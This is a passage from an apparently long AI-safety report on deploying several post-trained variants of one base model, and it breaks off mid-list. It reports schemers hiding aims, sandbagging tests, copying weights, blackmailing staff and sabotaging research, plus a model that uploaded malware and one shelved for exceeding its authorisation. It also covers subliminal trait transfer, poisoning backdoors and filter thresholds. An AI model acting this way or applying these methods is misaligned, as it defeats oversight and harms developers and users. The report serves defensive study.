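Variants trained with different recipes can also become more alike if they learn from one another. One way this happens is imitation. In Google DeepMind's experiments, models took on some of the behavior of whichever model had written their demonstrations. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

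Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
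4. A student model trains on the rest, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a student whose teacher prefers owls also mentions owls when answering everyday questions.

Cloud and colleagues' theory depends on the two models having the same starting point. According to the summary by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training on a teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version needs only one training step. Let the base model have weights *w* and the teacher *w* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave it the trait. On a given number prompt, the teacher's output differs from the base model's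 by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If a student starts at *w* and takes a small step towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

*s* = η · *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

*s* · *d* = η · ‖*Jd*‖²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect its output for that prompt. Otherwise, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even if the prompt has nothing to do with animals. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so this isn't guaranteed.

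The same reasoning applies to two variants that are both still close to their base. If their weights are *w* + *a* and *w* + *b*, training the second on the first's output moves it partly in the direction *a* − *b*, towards the first. Each exchange of data would undo a little of the difference the recipes created.

### How much the shared base matters

Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models (160 million parameters) trained on the same text. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The last column gives the median increase among affected students, in percentage points.

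| What teacher and student share | Students affected | Median increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second family, OLMo, the median was 9.6 points with the same base and 2.1 to 3.4 points with different bases. In both families, transfer was much stronger with a shared base, but some occurred without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in practice.

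The advantage that a shared base gives to trait transfer seems to disappear in on-policy distillation. In this method, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models. In 13 of the 30, that teacher passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own base.

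The effect can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In the same experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. A developer who checks that variant A doesn't change variant B would therefore also need to test whether B changes A.

Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best adapter size. The share was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all of Pythia's weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect from prompted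 teachers in only one of four models. It found none for the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

A willingness to deceive overseers is probably more like that idea than like a fondness for wolves. Subliminal learning is a reason to be cautious about sharing data, but there is little evidence yet that it would make two frontier variants dangerous in the same way.

### Traits that pass through grades

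A variant can influence another by scoring its outputs during training, without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen "student" models write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model, prompted or trained to express love for a certain animal, scored each list, and these scores were the student's only training signal. Kim and Choi then compared the student with a copy trained using a judge assigned a different animal.

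When the judge and the student came from the same model, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 combinations of model, animals and list type. The transfer disappeared in the two combinations where the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges. The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the models rarely changed which animal they named.

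None of the 46 combinations showed a clear effect when the judge came from the other model family, and neither did any of the 16 tests with larger judges. These results don't rule out a weaker effect, but they suggest that a shared base matters more for scores than for on-policy distillation.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student's preferences shifted at some point in training in seven of twelve combinations, and in four of those its answers shifted too. In two of the seven, the student ended up further from the judge's preference.

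Preference data can carry traits in two other ways. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge passed traits to a neutral student by marking which of two answers was better, which conveys only one bit per pair. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an effect that requires no new labels. A teacher with a hidden instruction selects the existing pairs in which the instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the chosen answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them produces the instructed behaviour, even in students built from a different model.

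### What a developer would have to keep separate

To keep variants different, a developer would have to stop any variant from doing the following for another:

- writing or revising its demonstrations
- supplying the probabilities for distillation
- labelling or selecting its preference data
- scoring its attempts in reinforcement learning

Variants that are kept apart can still pick up shared traits if a single outside model supplies training data and grades for all of them. In the experiment with four ethical documents, for instance, one larger model wrote the revised answers for every variant. The safest arrangement would give each variant a different source of data and grades, with people doing some of the work, but developers have a strong incentive to use their best current model for everything.

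If a developer trains variant B on conversations with real users, and some of those users were talking to variant A, then A has written part of B's data. The developer would therefore need to keep records of which models wrote, selected or graded each dataset, including earlier models that helped produce it.

Developers still need this separation even if they remove visibly bad examples. Evans's team had already filtered out numbers associated with owls, and he told Qureshi that a misaligned teacher's traits might remain in subtler patterns or appear in one student but not another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a partial check that searches for a prompt describing what a dataset would teach, then has another model guess the hidden trait from that prompt. The method detected traits in selected preference data, so a developer could use something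 similar to check a dataset before sharing it between variants.

### Defects that need another pretraining run or a filtered corpus

Separate post-training data can't remove a defect that every variant inherited. A second pretraining run can help if the defect arose by chance in the first run. In the jailbreak study described earlier, models from separate runs on the same text had less similar weaknesses than models from one base. In the earlier cost example, spreading five variants across two bases would raise the total from 15 units to 25.

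However, a second pretraining run on the same text would probably not remove the poison. Souly and colleagues trained each of their models with three random seeds, and 250 poisoned documents reliably created the backdoor. Forking shortly before the end of pretraining would help even less. If the poison is spread evenly through the data, models forked with 1% of training left would already have trained on 99% of it.

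The second run would need a corpus without the poison, and collecting more web text might not provide one. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses. The altered text would make up to about 0.27% of the corpus behind the OLMo models. Two corpora that both include Wikipedia could therefore contain the same poison.

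Filtering has to be very thorough to help. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into a corpus, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The filter would have to catch more than 96% to leave fewer than 100, which was too few in their tests. Other backdoors may need more or fewer documents.

Some harmful data may also get past any filter that checks one document at a time. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as his favourite soup and composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

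Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require human approval for risky commands. These limits apply to every variant, including any with an undiscovered backdoor.

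## One best recipe or a maintained portfolio

A developer with several variants of one base model can deploy only the one that tests best, or deploy several at once. The 2025 blog post *The Case for Mixed Deployment* argues for deploying several because of the risk from schemers, models that hide misaligned aims and cooperate until they see a chance to act on them.

The post considers any mixture of models, including models from different companies. Variants of one base model are a harder case because they have more in common.

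### The danger-function model

A February 2026 follow-up formalizes the argument. With probability *p*, something the variants share, such as their base model, makes training tend to produce schemers. Each variant independently departs from the shared tendency with probability ε. Among many variants, the share of schemers is therefore 1 − ε if the shared tendency is toward scheming and ε if it is not.

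The danger function is *c* · *x*^η, where *x* is the share of schemers and *c* is the probability of catastrophe if every variant schemes. The exponent η sets the shape. If η is 1, danger grows in proportion to the share of schemers. If η is 3, the function is convex, and a deployment with half schemers is only an eighth as dangerous as one with nothing but schemers. If η is 0.5, the function is concave, and half schemers are already 71% as dangerous as all schemers. Averaging over the good and bad cases gives

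risk = *p* · *c* · (1 − ε)^η + (1 − *p*) · *c* · ε^η

At ε = 0 the variants are all alike, and the risk is *p* · *c*, the same as for a single recipe. The table shows how the risk changes as the variants become less alike, with *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 1.

| ε | Expected share of schemers | Risk if η = 3 | Risk if η = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 20.6% | 0.194 | 0.279 |
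| 0.1 | 26% | 0.147 | 0.443 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 0.089 | 0.625 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

When η = 3, raising ε from 0 to 1/3 cuts the risk by more than half, even though it doubles the expected share of schemers. The share rises because the shared cause is usually good, so most departures from it turn a good variant into a schemer. But at this η a minority of schemers does little harm. The danger rises only from 0 to 0.04 if the shared cause is good, and falls from 1 to 0.30 if it is bad.

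More variety is not always better, even with a convex function. The risk is lowest when

ε/(1 − ε) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/(η − 1))

which gives ε = 1/3 in this example. Beyond that point, the extra schemers cost more than the extra honest variants save.

With η = 0.5, even a 1% departure rate raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.28. The follow-up concludes that any diversification hurts when η is below 1. This is true when *p* is at most one half but can be false when *p* is higher. With *p* = 0.9, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the risk is 0.885, slightly below the 0.90 for identical variants, though departure rates below about 0.05 still raise it. When the shared cause is nearly always bad, most departures turn a schemer into an honest model, and enough of them outweigh the harm from the rest. Nobody should deploy a model that is 90% likely to scheme, so the exception has little practical use, but it shows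 that the effect of diversification depends on *p* as well as on the shape of the danger function.

ε matters just as much. The evidence on what variants inherit suggests that ε could be very small for some flaws and much larger for behaviour that the recipes demonstrate directly. At ε = 0.01 and η = 3, the whole portfolio lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. A developer who could lower *p* from 20% to 19% by improving a single recipe would gain more.

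### Variants that a recipe rescues or spoils

The formula assumes that a recipe rescues a variant from a bad shared cause as often as it spoils one when the shared cause is good. There is no reason to expect the two rates to be equal. If *r* is the chance of a rescue and *s* the chance of spoiling, the formula becomes

risk = *p* · *c* · (1 − *r*)^η + (1 − *p*) · *c* · *s*^η

With *p* at 0.2, *c* at 1 and η at 3, the risk falls to 0.059 if recipes rescue a third of the variants and never spoil one. If they rescue 5% and spoil a third, the risk is 0.201, slightly worse than with one recipe even though the danger function is convex. If η is instead 0.5, recipes that rescue a third and spoil none lower the risk to 0.163, so diversity can help even when the function is concave.

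Existing experiments don't show which rate is higher. Training on narrow bad data can misalign a whole model, but a small amount of good data can suppress the misalignment. Testing should help the developer, who can discard any variant that is visibly misaligned, but it won't remove a variant that has become a schemer and passes the tests.

*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, objects that variety doesn't help unless developers know how to make at least some AIs good. If they knew how to make one in ten good, making a great many different ones might secure people a tenth of the universe. The objection amounts to doubting that *r* is above zero. If *r* = 0, diversification doesn't change the bad case and can only make the good case worse.

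The argument also assumes that the developer has many variants. With only a few, the share of schemers varies by chance, and this variation raises the risk because the danger function is convex. At ε = 1/3 and η = 3, the risk with two variants is 0.233, which is higher than with the single recipe. It falls to 0.183 with three variants, 0.144 with five and 0.116 with ten, compared with 0.089 in the limit.

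The formula also treats all variants as equally trustworthy, which is unrealistic. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* allows for differences in trust in an example with ten types of AI, one that seems innocent and nine that seem suspicious. There is a 20% chance that all ten scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases, the innocent type schemes with probability 10% and each suspicious type independently schemes with probability 20%.

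With η = 5, deploying only the innocent type gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. The best mixture, in which the innocent type makes up about 19% and each suspicious type 9%, lowers that to about 20%, so adding less trustworthy models makes the deployment safer. If danger were proportional to the share of schemers, the same mixture would raise the chance of catastrophe to 31%.

Nearly all of the remaining 20% comes from the case in which every type schemes, where no mixture can help. That case might well be more likely for variants of one base model. If its probability were 50% and that of the mixed case were 30%, the same mixture would lower the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 50%.

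### Whether an honest variant outweighs a schemer

The danger function is convex if a few honest models can prevent a catastrophe that most of the others are working towards. According to *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an honest model could reveal the signals that schemers use to coordinate, and people could use those signals to set traps. It could point out a backdoor's trigger in code that the other models had called safe, and people could check whether it was right. It could also do its best on capability tests that schemers fail on purpose, revealing the abilities they are hiding. A shared base would help here because one variant's abilities are a good guide to another's.

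The function is concave if a few schemers can cause a catastrophe on their own. One schemer might copy its weights to an outside server, blackmail an employee or poison the training data of later models. It might also sabotage research, and the post suggests that corrupting 5% of the work might be enough for some projects.

The post's author expects the convex mechanisms to dominate. He or she considers leaked secrets, sabotaged research and blackmail the best counterexamples, but hopes developers can control them. No experiment supports this judgement. Most ways an honest model helps also require people to listen and investigate, whereas a schemer may need only one opportunity.

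A single model can act quickly. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. People removed the malware within an hour. There is no suggestion that the model was scheming. A second, better-behaved model running elsewhere would not have prevented the upload.

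Most deployments face both kinds of threat, and the concave ones weigh more heavily in the total risk. At ε = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, diversification lowers the risk from threats with η = 3 by 5 points and raises the risk from threats with η = 0.5 by 24 points. It therefore raises the total risk if concave threats account for more than about 18% of the danger when every variant schemes, so a portfolio can be the worse choice even if most threats are convex.

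A reply posted under *The Case for Mixed Deployment* compares the two options numerically, with weight theft as the threat. In its pure deployment, the model has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model watched only by a copy of itself succeeds 30% of the time, the overall risk is 15%. In its mixed deployment, an aligned model takes a random half of the actions and a misaligned model takes the rest. The mixture is safer only if the misaligned model succeeds less than 15% of the time.

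The commenter gives two reasons why a misaligned model's chances of a successful attack might fall. First, the model has half as many opportunities, but after consulting two researchers who had studied such attacks, the commenter suspects this matters very little. Second, an aligned model may be better at catching the misaligned model than a copy of it would be. The commenter thinks this effect is larger, but is unsure whether it would halve the risk.

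The commenter still favours mixed deployments, mainly because a developer does not have to assign actions at random. The least suspicious model can do the work while others check it. The developer can also change the mixture in response to evidence, for instance by withdrawing a model that has behaved suspiciously. The formula does not account for such changes because it keeps each model's share fixed.

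The reply also proposes an experiment that would measure part of the danger function. Researchers would give a team two powerful models, each either aligned or secretly trained to insert backdoors into code. The team would win by solving programming tasks without letting a backdoor through, or by proving that one of the models was misaligned. Comparing equally useful aligned, misaligned and mixed pairs would show whether one aligned model removes more than half of the danger. To test the strategy in this report, the researchers should post-train both models from the same base model.

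Two schemers with different training may be less dangerous than two copies of one schemer, because their goals may conflict and they may coordinate less easily. The post's calculation leaves this out, which its author considers conservative. Another commenter worried that the schemers might be biased in the same direction and collude. That worry seems stronger for variants of one base model.

### The case for one recipe

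A developer that improves a single recipe can put all its staff, data and testing into lowering *p*, and lowering *p* helps whatever the shape of the danger function. There is some evidence that concentrated work is effective. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and tested several Claude models against them. Newer models trained on the constitution broke the rules much less often than older models did. But the newer models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the constitution.

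Even after the improvement, Claude sometimes used fabricated data, and some rules conflicted, as when an operator instructed the model to lie. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude always follows everything in its constitution, according to the Harvard Gazette.

One model is easier to test thoroughly. If the developer splits the 46,000 failure-free tests from the earlier example evenly among five variants, each gets 9,200, which supports a failure-rate limit of about one in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. Some tests of one variant may also provide evidence about the others, but only to the extent that the variants are alike.

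With a single model, an attacker also can't search for a weaker variant. If each of five variants complies with a given harmful request 2% of the time, independently, an attacker who tries all five will succeed with probability 9.6%. Highly correlated failures would be an advantage here, because the attacker's chance would stay at 2% if all five variants complied on exactly the same occasions.

Finally, a developer can train several variants, test them all and deploy only the best. This uses variety without deploying any variant that tested worse, and it is hard to improve on for failures that tests can detect. If 20% of candidates are schemers, and the tests catch half of the schemers and pass every honest model, a candidate that passes has an 11% chance of being a schemer.

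Selection can't help with failures that the tests miss. A schemer that recognises every test will pass them all, and it may look better than an honest model that makes ordinary mistakes. If the schemers in the example always pass and honest models fail 10% of the time, testing removes only honest candidates, and the chance that a passing candidate is a schemer rises slightly, from 20% to 22%.

The choice between one recipe and a portfolio therefore depends partly on which failures the developer fears. Selection is safer and takes fewer resources when the failure is a bad habit that shows up in ordinary tests. A portfolio may offer protection against hidden scheming that selection cannot, provided the recipes sometimes produce a variant that doesn't scheme and the danger function is convex enough. Both approaches also need the variants to differ, since a developer has no good candidate to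 select if they all share the same hidden flaw.

### Four arguments for many constitutions

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* gives four arguments for building many kinds of AI from many sets of values. The first is that diversification reduces risk, which is premise 4 of the strategy. The other three, about political legitimacy, emergent value and value lock-in, could all hold even if the resulting AIs failed in exactly the same situations.

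The argument from legitimacy is that no single company should choose one set of values for AI systems that everybody uses. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, measured how well existing models match what people want. They inferred how 23 frontier models rank safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and put the same kinds of trade-off to 1,649 people in the United States. Each of the five values came first for some people, but none came first for as many as a third. None of the models put helpfulness or autonomy first, so 37% of people had no model that shared their first priority.

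Newer models also seemed to match some of those users less well. In five of six model families, they gave autonomy less weight than older versions did, mostly in situations where safety was not at stake. If this continues, competition between companies won't produce the missing variety.

More choice doesn't by itself make the choices legitimate, because the company still writes every constitution. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 people from across the United States, who would serve two-year terms after three months of instruction. Government agencies could then buy only models that follow one of the council's constitutions. A developer could meet this requirement with variants of one base model, but the council would choose constitutions for their values and would have no particular reason to choose ones that made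 the models' failures less correlated.

Emergent value means benefits that a combination of AIs produces but none of them would produce alone. For example, a cautious variant and an adventurous one might produce a better research plan together than either would separately. This requires the variants to approach a problem in usefully different ways. Those differences could come from different values, but they could also come from different training tasks.

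Value lock-in happens when one set of values gains lasting control over the future. If a company's only constitution contained a moral mistake and its AI systems came to make most important decisions, people might never correct it. Several constitutions would at least keep alternatives in use. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders is 10,000 to a million, if each differs from the others as much as two randomly chosen people do. The estimate concerns powerholders, not AI models, and deliberately leaves out fairness and other reasons to spread power. Still, five constitutions from one company would add little variety on that scale.

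These aims can also conflict with safety, because some users' values may make an AI more likely to resist correction. Shared rules on honesty and human oversight would limit that danger, but they would exclude anyone who objects to them.

### Portfolios for failures and portfolios for users

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use "portfolio" for a set of models that serves people with different preferences. Their algorithm, PALM, starts with several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A user's preference is a list of weights *w* that add up to 1, and a model's value to that user is

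*J*(*w*) = *w*₁ · *R*₁ + … + *w*_d · *R*_d − penalty

where *R*₁ to *R*_d are the model's average scores on the *d* reward functions and the penalty measures how far it has moved from the starting model. A set of models counts as a portfolio if, for every possible *w*, at least one of them comes within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable value.

PALM first lays a grid over the possible weights. It then trains a model for a grid point only if it can't show that an existing model is good enough there. Finally, it removes models the portfolio doesn't need. In experiments, its portfolios generally came closer to the best achievable values than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

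The algorithm also comes with a limit on the number of models:

*d* · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(*d* − 1)

Smaller values of μ and α mean stricter tolerances. With both at 0.1, the worst-case limit is about 280 models for two reward functions and 59,000 for three. The search and removal steps are meant to keep the actual number much smaller, but the guarantee still weakens quickly as users care about more things.

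Such a portfolio can serve everybody well and still offer little protection against shared failures, because all its models learn from the same reward functions. Suppose the helpfulness score overrates a deceptive answer by one point, and the harmlessness score is unaffected by the deception. One variant weights helpfulness at 0.75 and another at 0.25. With a penalty strength β of 0.25, the formula for the reinforcement learning optimum implies that training multiplies the odds of the deceptive answer by 20 in the first variant and by 2.7 in the second. Both variants deceive more than the starting model, and on the same prompts.

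The removal step can also discard models that a developer worried about hidden failures would want to keep. PALM needs only one of two models with identical scores, since the second is redundant for serving users. But if the two came from different recipes and fail in different situations, the second is valuable as a hedge. A developer who wants both benefits would have to consider both the variants' scores and how correlated their failures are, and would probably need more variants than either aim alone requires.

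How the developer assigns variants also matters. If a portfolio gives each user only the variant that suits them, and nobody compares it with the others, a hidden flaw in that variant affects all of its users until someone notices.

### What a portfolio costs

In the earlier cost example, training five variants costs 15 units, only 4 more than training one model. The example leaves out most of the other costs. Some of these depend on whether the developer runs all five variants or keeps four in reserve.

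| Cost | One recipe | Five variants in use | One in use, four in reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 11 units | 15 units | 15 units |
| Models to test fully before the first release | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Sets of weights to serve | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| After a serious flaw in one model | Retrain it | Move its work to the others | Test and release a reserve |

Kim, Moondra and colleagues point out that human review and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can be expensive for each candidate. Serving several models also adds storage and operating costs. A company running five models instead of one can no longer spread demand over all its machines, so it needs spare capacity for each model or has to keep loading different weights.

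A developer using a portfolio also has to measure how often the variants fail together. Five variants form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. The developer can calculate the failure correlation for every pair from one set of shared tests, but someone still has to investigate the joint failures. Updating a variant may also change how often it fails together with the others.

*From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about AI systems that develop in different directions. They could be as safe as uniform systems under strict conditions, including fixed ethical limits, full audit records and the ability to undo changes. Meeting those conditions takes more monitoring and auditing than uniform systems need, and only experience can show whether the variety is worth it.

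Keeping recipes apart also requires separate data, graders and tasks, which may cost more than the extra post-training runs. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut this spending first, because users wouldn't notice.

Keeping variants in reserve avoids the cost of serving them and most of the early testing, but it gives up the protection of having honest models working alongside schemers. A variant that was ready in spring may also lack the skills users expect in autumn, and further training to update it could make it less safe or more like the model it is meant to replace.

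### Replacing a variant that fails

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the reserve approach. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

With a shared base, the developer can abandon a failed variant without losing the most expensive part of its work. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI had alternatives ready, so the case shows replacement after a failure rather than a maintained portfolio. The tests also caught this failure before release. Having other variants in reserve would not have helped OpenAI notice a failure that the tests missed.

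A failure is also evidence about the base model. In the danger-function model, if one variant schemes, the shared cause is more likely to be bad, so the next variant is more likely to scheme too. With *p* = 0.2, the chances are as follows.

| ε | Chance that the first variant schemes | Chance that the second does, if the first did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 21% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 65% |
| 1/3 | 40% | 44% |

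If the recipes make little difference, going back to the same base after a failure will probably produce the same failure. If they make a large difference, the developer can treat the second variant almost as a fresh start. The table's figures are for scheming, but GPT-6.1 Astra's failure may have had a more ordinary cause, such as training tasks that rewarded it for exceeding its instructions. If OpenAI found and removed the cause in the recipe, the next variant's chances would be better than the table suggests.

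Repeated replacement is also risky because the developer may keep training new variants until one passes. Suppose the base is so bad that every variant made from it schemes, and the tests catch each schemer 90% of the time, independently. The first variant has a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. If one does, the developer would release a schemer. To guard against this, the developer can hold back some tests for the final candidate and count the earlier failures as evidence against the base.

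## Cross-checks between variants

A developer who deploys only one variant can still use the others to check it. The developer can compare the variants' answers to the same prompts, have one variant review another's work, let them vote or debate, or compare their internal activity.

### The same prompts for every variant

In the simplest check, the developer gives every variant the same prompts and samples several answers from each. A model sorts the answers by behavior rather than wording, and people examine the prompts on which the variants behaved differently. If four variants admit that they couldn't run some code and the fifth claims the code ran without errors, someone should look at the fifth variant's logs.

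Comparing variants can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. People write benchmarks, so these cover only risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested automated ways to find unexpected differences between two models. A comparison by a language model did about as well as one based on the models' internal features, and it typically found more abstract differences in behaviour.

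Variants with different principles documents will also disagree for harmless reasons. If one document allows breaking a promise in a case where another forbids it, the resulting disagreements are not evidence of hidden flaws. Prompts about rules that all the documents share, such as honesty towards the developer, should produce fewer of these false alarms.

Cross-checks miss every failure that all the variants share. In an earlier example, two variants each failed on 5% of inputs and failed together on 2.5%, so half of each variant's failures would cause no disagreement. If their failures were independent, cross-checks would miss only a twentieth of them.

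People can estimate what the comparison misses by checking a random sample of the prompts on which the variants agreed. If they check 300 and find no failures, the failure rate among such prompts is probably below 1%. That limit is useful for ordinary mistakes but is of little use for rare deception, which people might not recognise anyway.

### One variant reviews another's work

In a review, one variant does the task and another checks the result. If the reviewer objects, a person decides which of them is right. In the simplest model, the reviewer solves the task itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the author's. The share of tasks with an undetected error is then

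P(author wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong)

The calculation assumes that the author is wrong on 10% of tasks and the reviewer is wrong on 60% of those. For the last term, Kim and colleagues' regression gives about 0.54 for two models with the same developer and architecture and 0.40 for unrelated models. The last column of the table also assumes that the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors it should catch.

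| Reviewer | Undetected errors | Undetected if the reviewer also misses a fifth of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Related model (0.54) | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Unrelated model (0.40) | 2.4% | 3.9% |

The last column is more realistic because real reviewers also miss errors they would not make themselves. A reviewer who can do a calculation correctly might still overlook a mistake in someone else's.

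On these figures, having a reviewer matters more than whether the reviewer is related to the author. A sibling could also do as well as an unrelated reviewer if it were more accurate. If it were wrong on only 40% of the author's errors, the simple formula gives 2.2% undetected, slightly less than with the unrelated reviewer. But siblings tend to find the same tasks hard, so a sibling might well be wrong on more than 60% of the author's errors.

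Reviews also produce false alarms. If the related reviewer is wrong on 10% of tasks overall, it will wrongly object to 4% of the author's work and rightly object to 6.8%, so more than a third of its objections will be mistaken.

### Judges favour models like themselves

The most direct evidence on how similarity affects review comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

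κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.7 and there are four options, *c*_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If the models agree 64% of the time, κ is 0.25. Unlike ρ, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

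The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, since the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the larger ones.

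In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). Shared mistakes could explain this even if the judge did not recognise the answers as coming from a related model.

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been fine-tuned for the task, using twelve pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' average of 79.2%. The gains were greater when the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and accuracy gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models.

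A sibling may therefore be a poor teacher as well as a lenient reviewer. These results are correlations, though, and Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable. A good way to attempt this might be to post-train several equally accurate siblings from one base with different recipes, then check whether a judge still favours those most like itself.

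### Voting and debate

In a vote, each variant answers without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer wins. Voting works well when the variants make mistakes mostly on different questions. If five variants each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if half of each variant's errors come from questions that all five get wrong, the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time.

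Goel and colleagues warn that juries of models could become less useful as capable models make more similar mistakes. They found this trend among 130 models from different developers, much as Kim and colleagues did in their data. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that ordinary post-training may not produce the variety this strategy needs.

A majority vote can also overrule the only variant that is right. If four variants approve a piece of sabotaged code and one objects, the developer should investigate the objection rather than accept the majority verdict. Investigating every dissent takes more work, though. If five variants each make a harmless mistake on 5% of tasks, independently of one another, at least one will dissent on about 23% of tasks.

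In a debate, the variants answer separately, then read one another's answers and arguments and revise their own. After a fixed number of rounds, a person or another model picks the best answer. Debate helps most when one variant can show that another is wrong, for example by pointing to the line where a proof fails.

Debate is less useful when all the variants start out wrong. With the figures used for review, two variants are both wrong on 6% of tasks, and they can correct those errors only if the discussion produces an answer that neither began with. The variants may also converge without becoming more accurate, as the copies did when they debated Fermi problems in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study. The developer should keep the first answers, because later agreement may hide a correct early objection.

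A mixed group outperforms copies of one model only if its members know different things without being much less accurate. In the same study, none of the mixtures did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model, although the teams averaged their estimates instead of debating. To test this for variants of one base model, researchers would compare a group trained with different recipes against an equally accurate group whose members differ only in random seed.

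### Comparing internal activity

A shared base makes it easier to compare models' internal activity, which consists of lists of numbers. Variants start from the same weights, so each position in a list tends to keep its meaning from one variant to another, and a developer can subtract one variant's list from another's. In two separately pretrained networks, the hundredth number in one list has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other.

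Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject:

1. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens.
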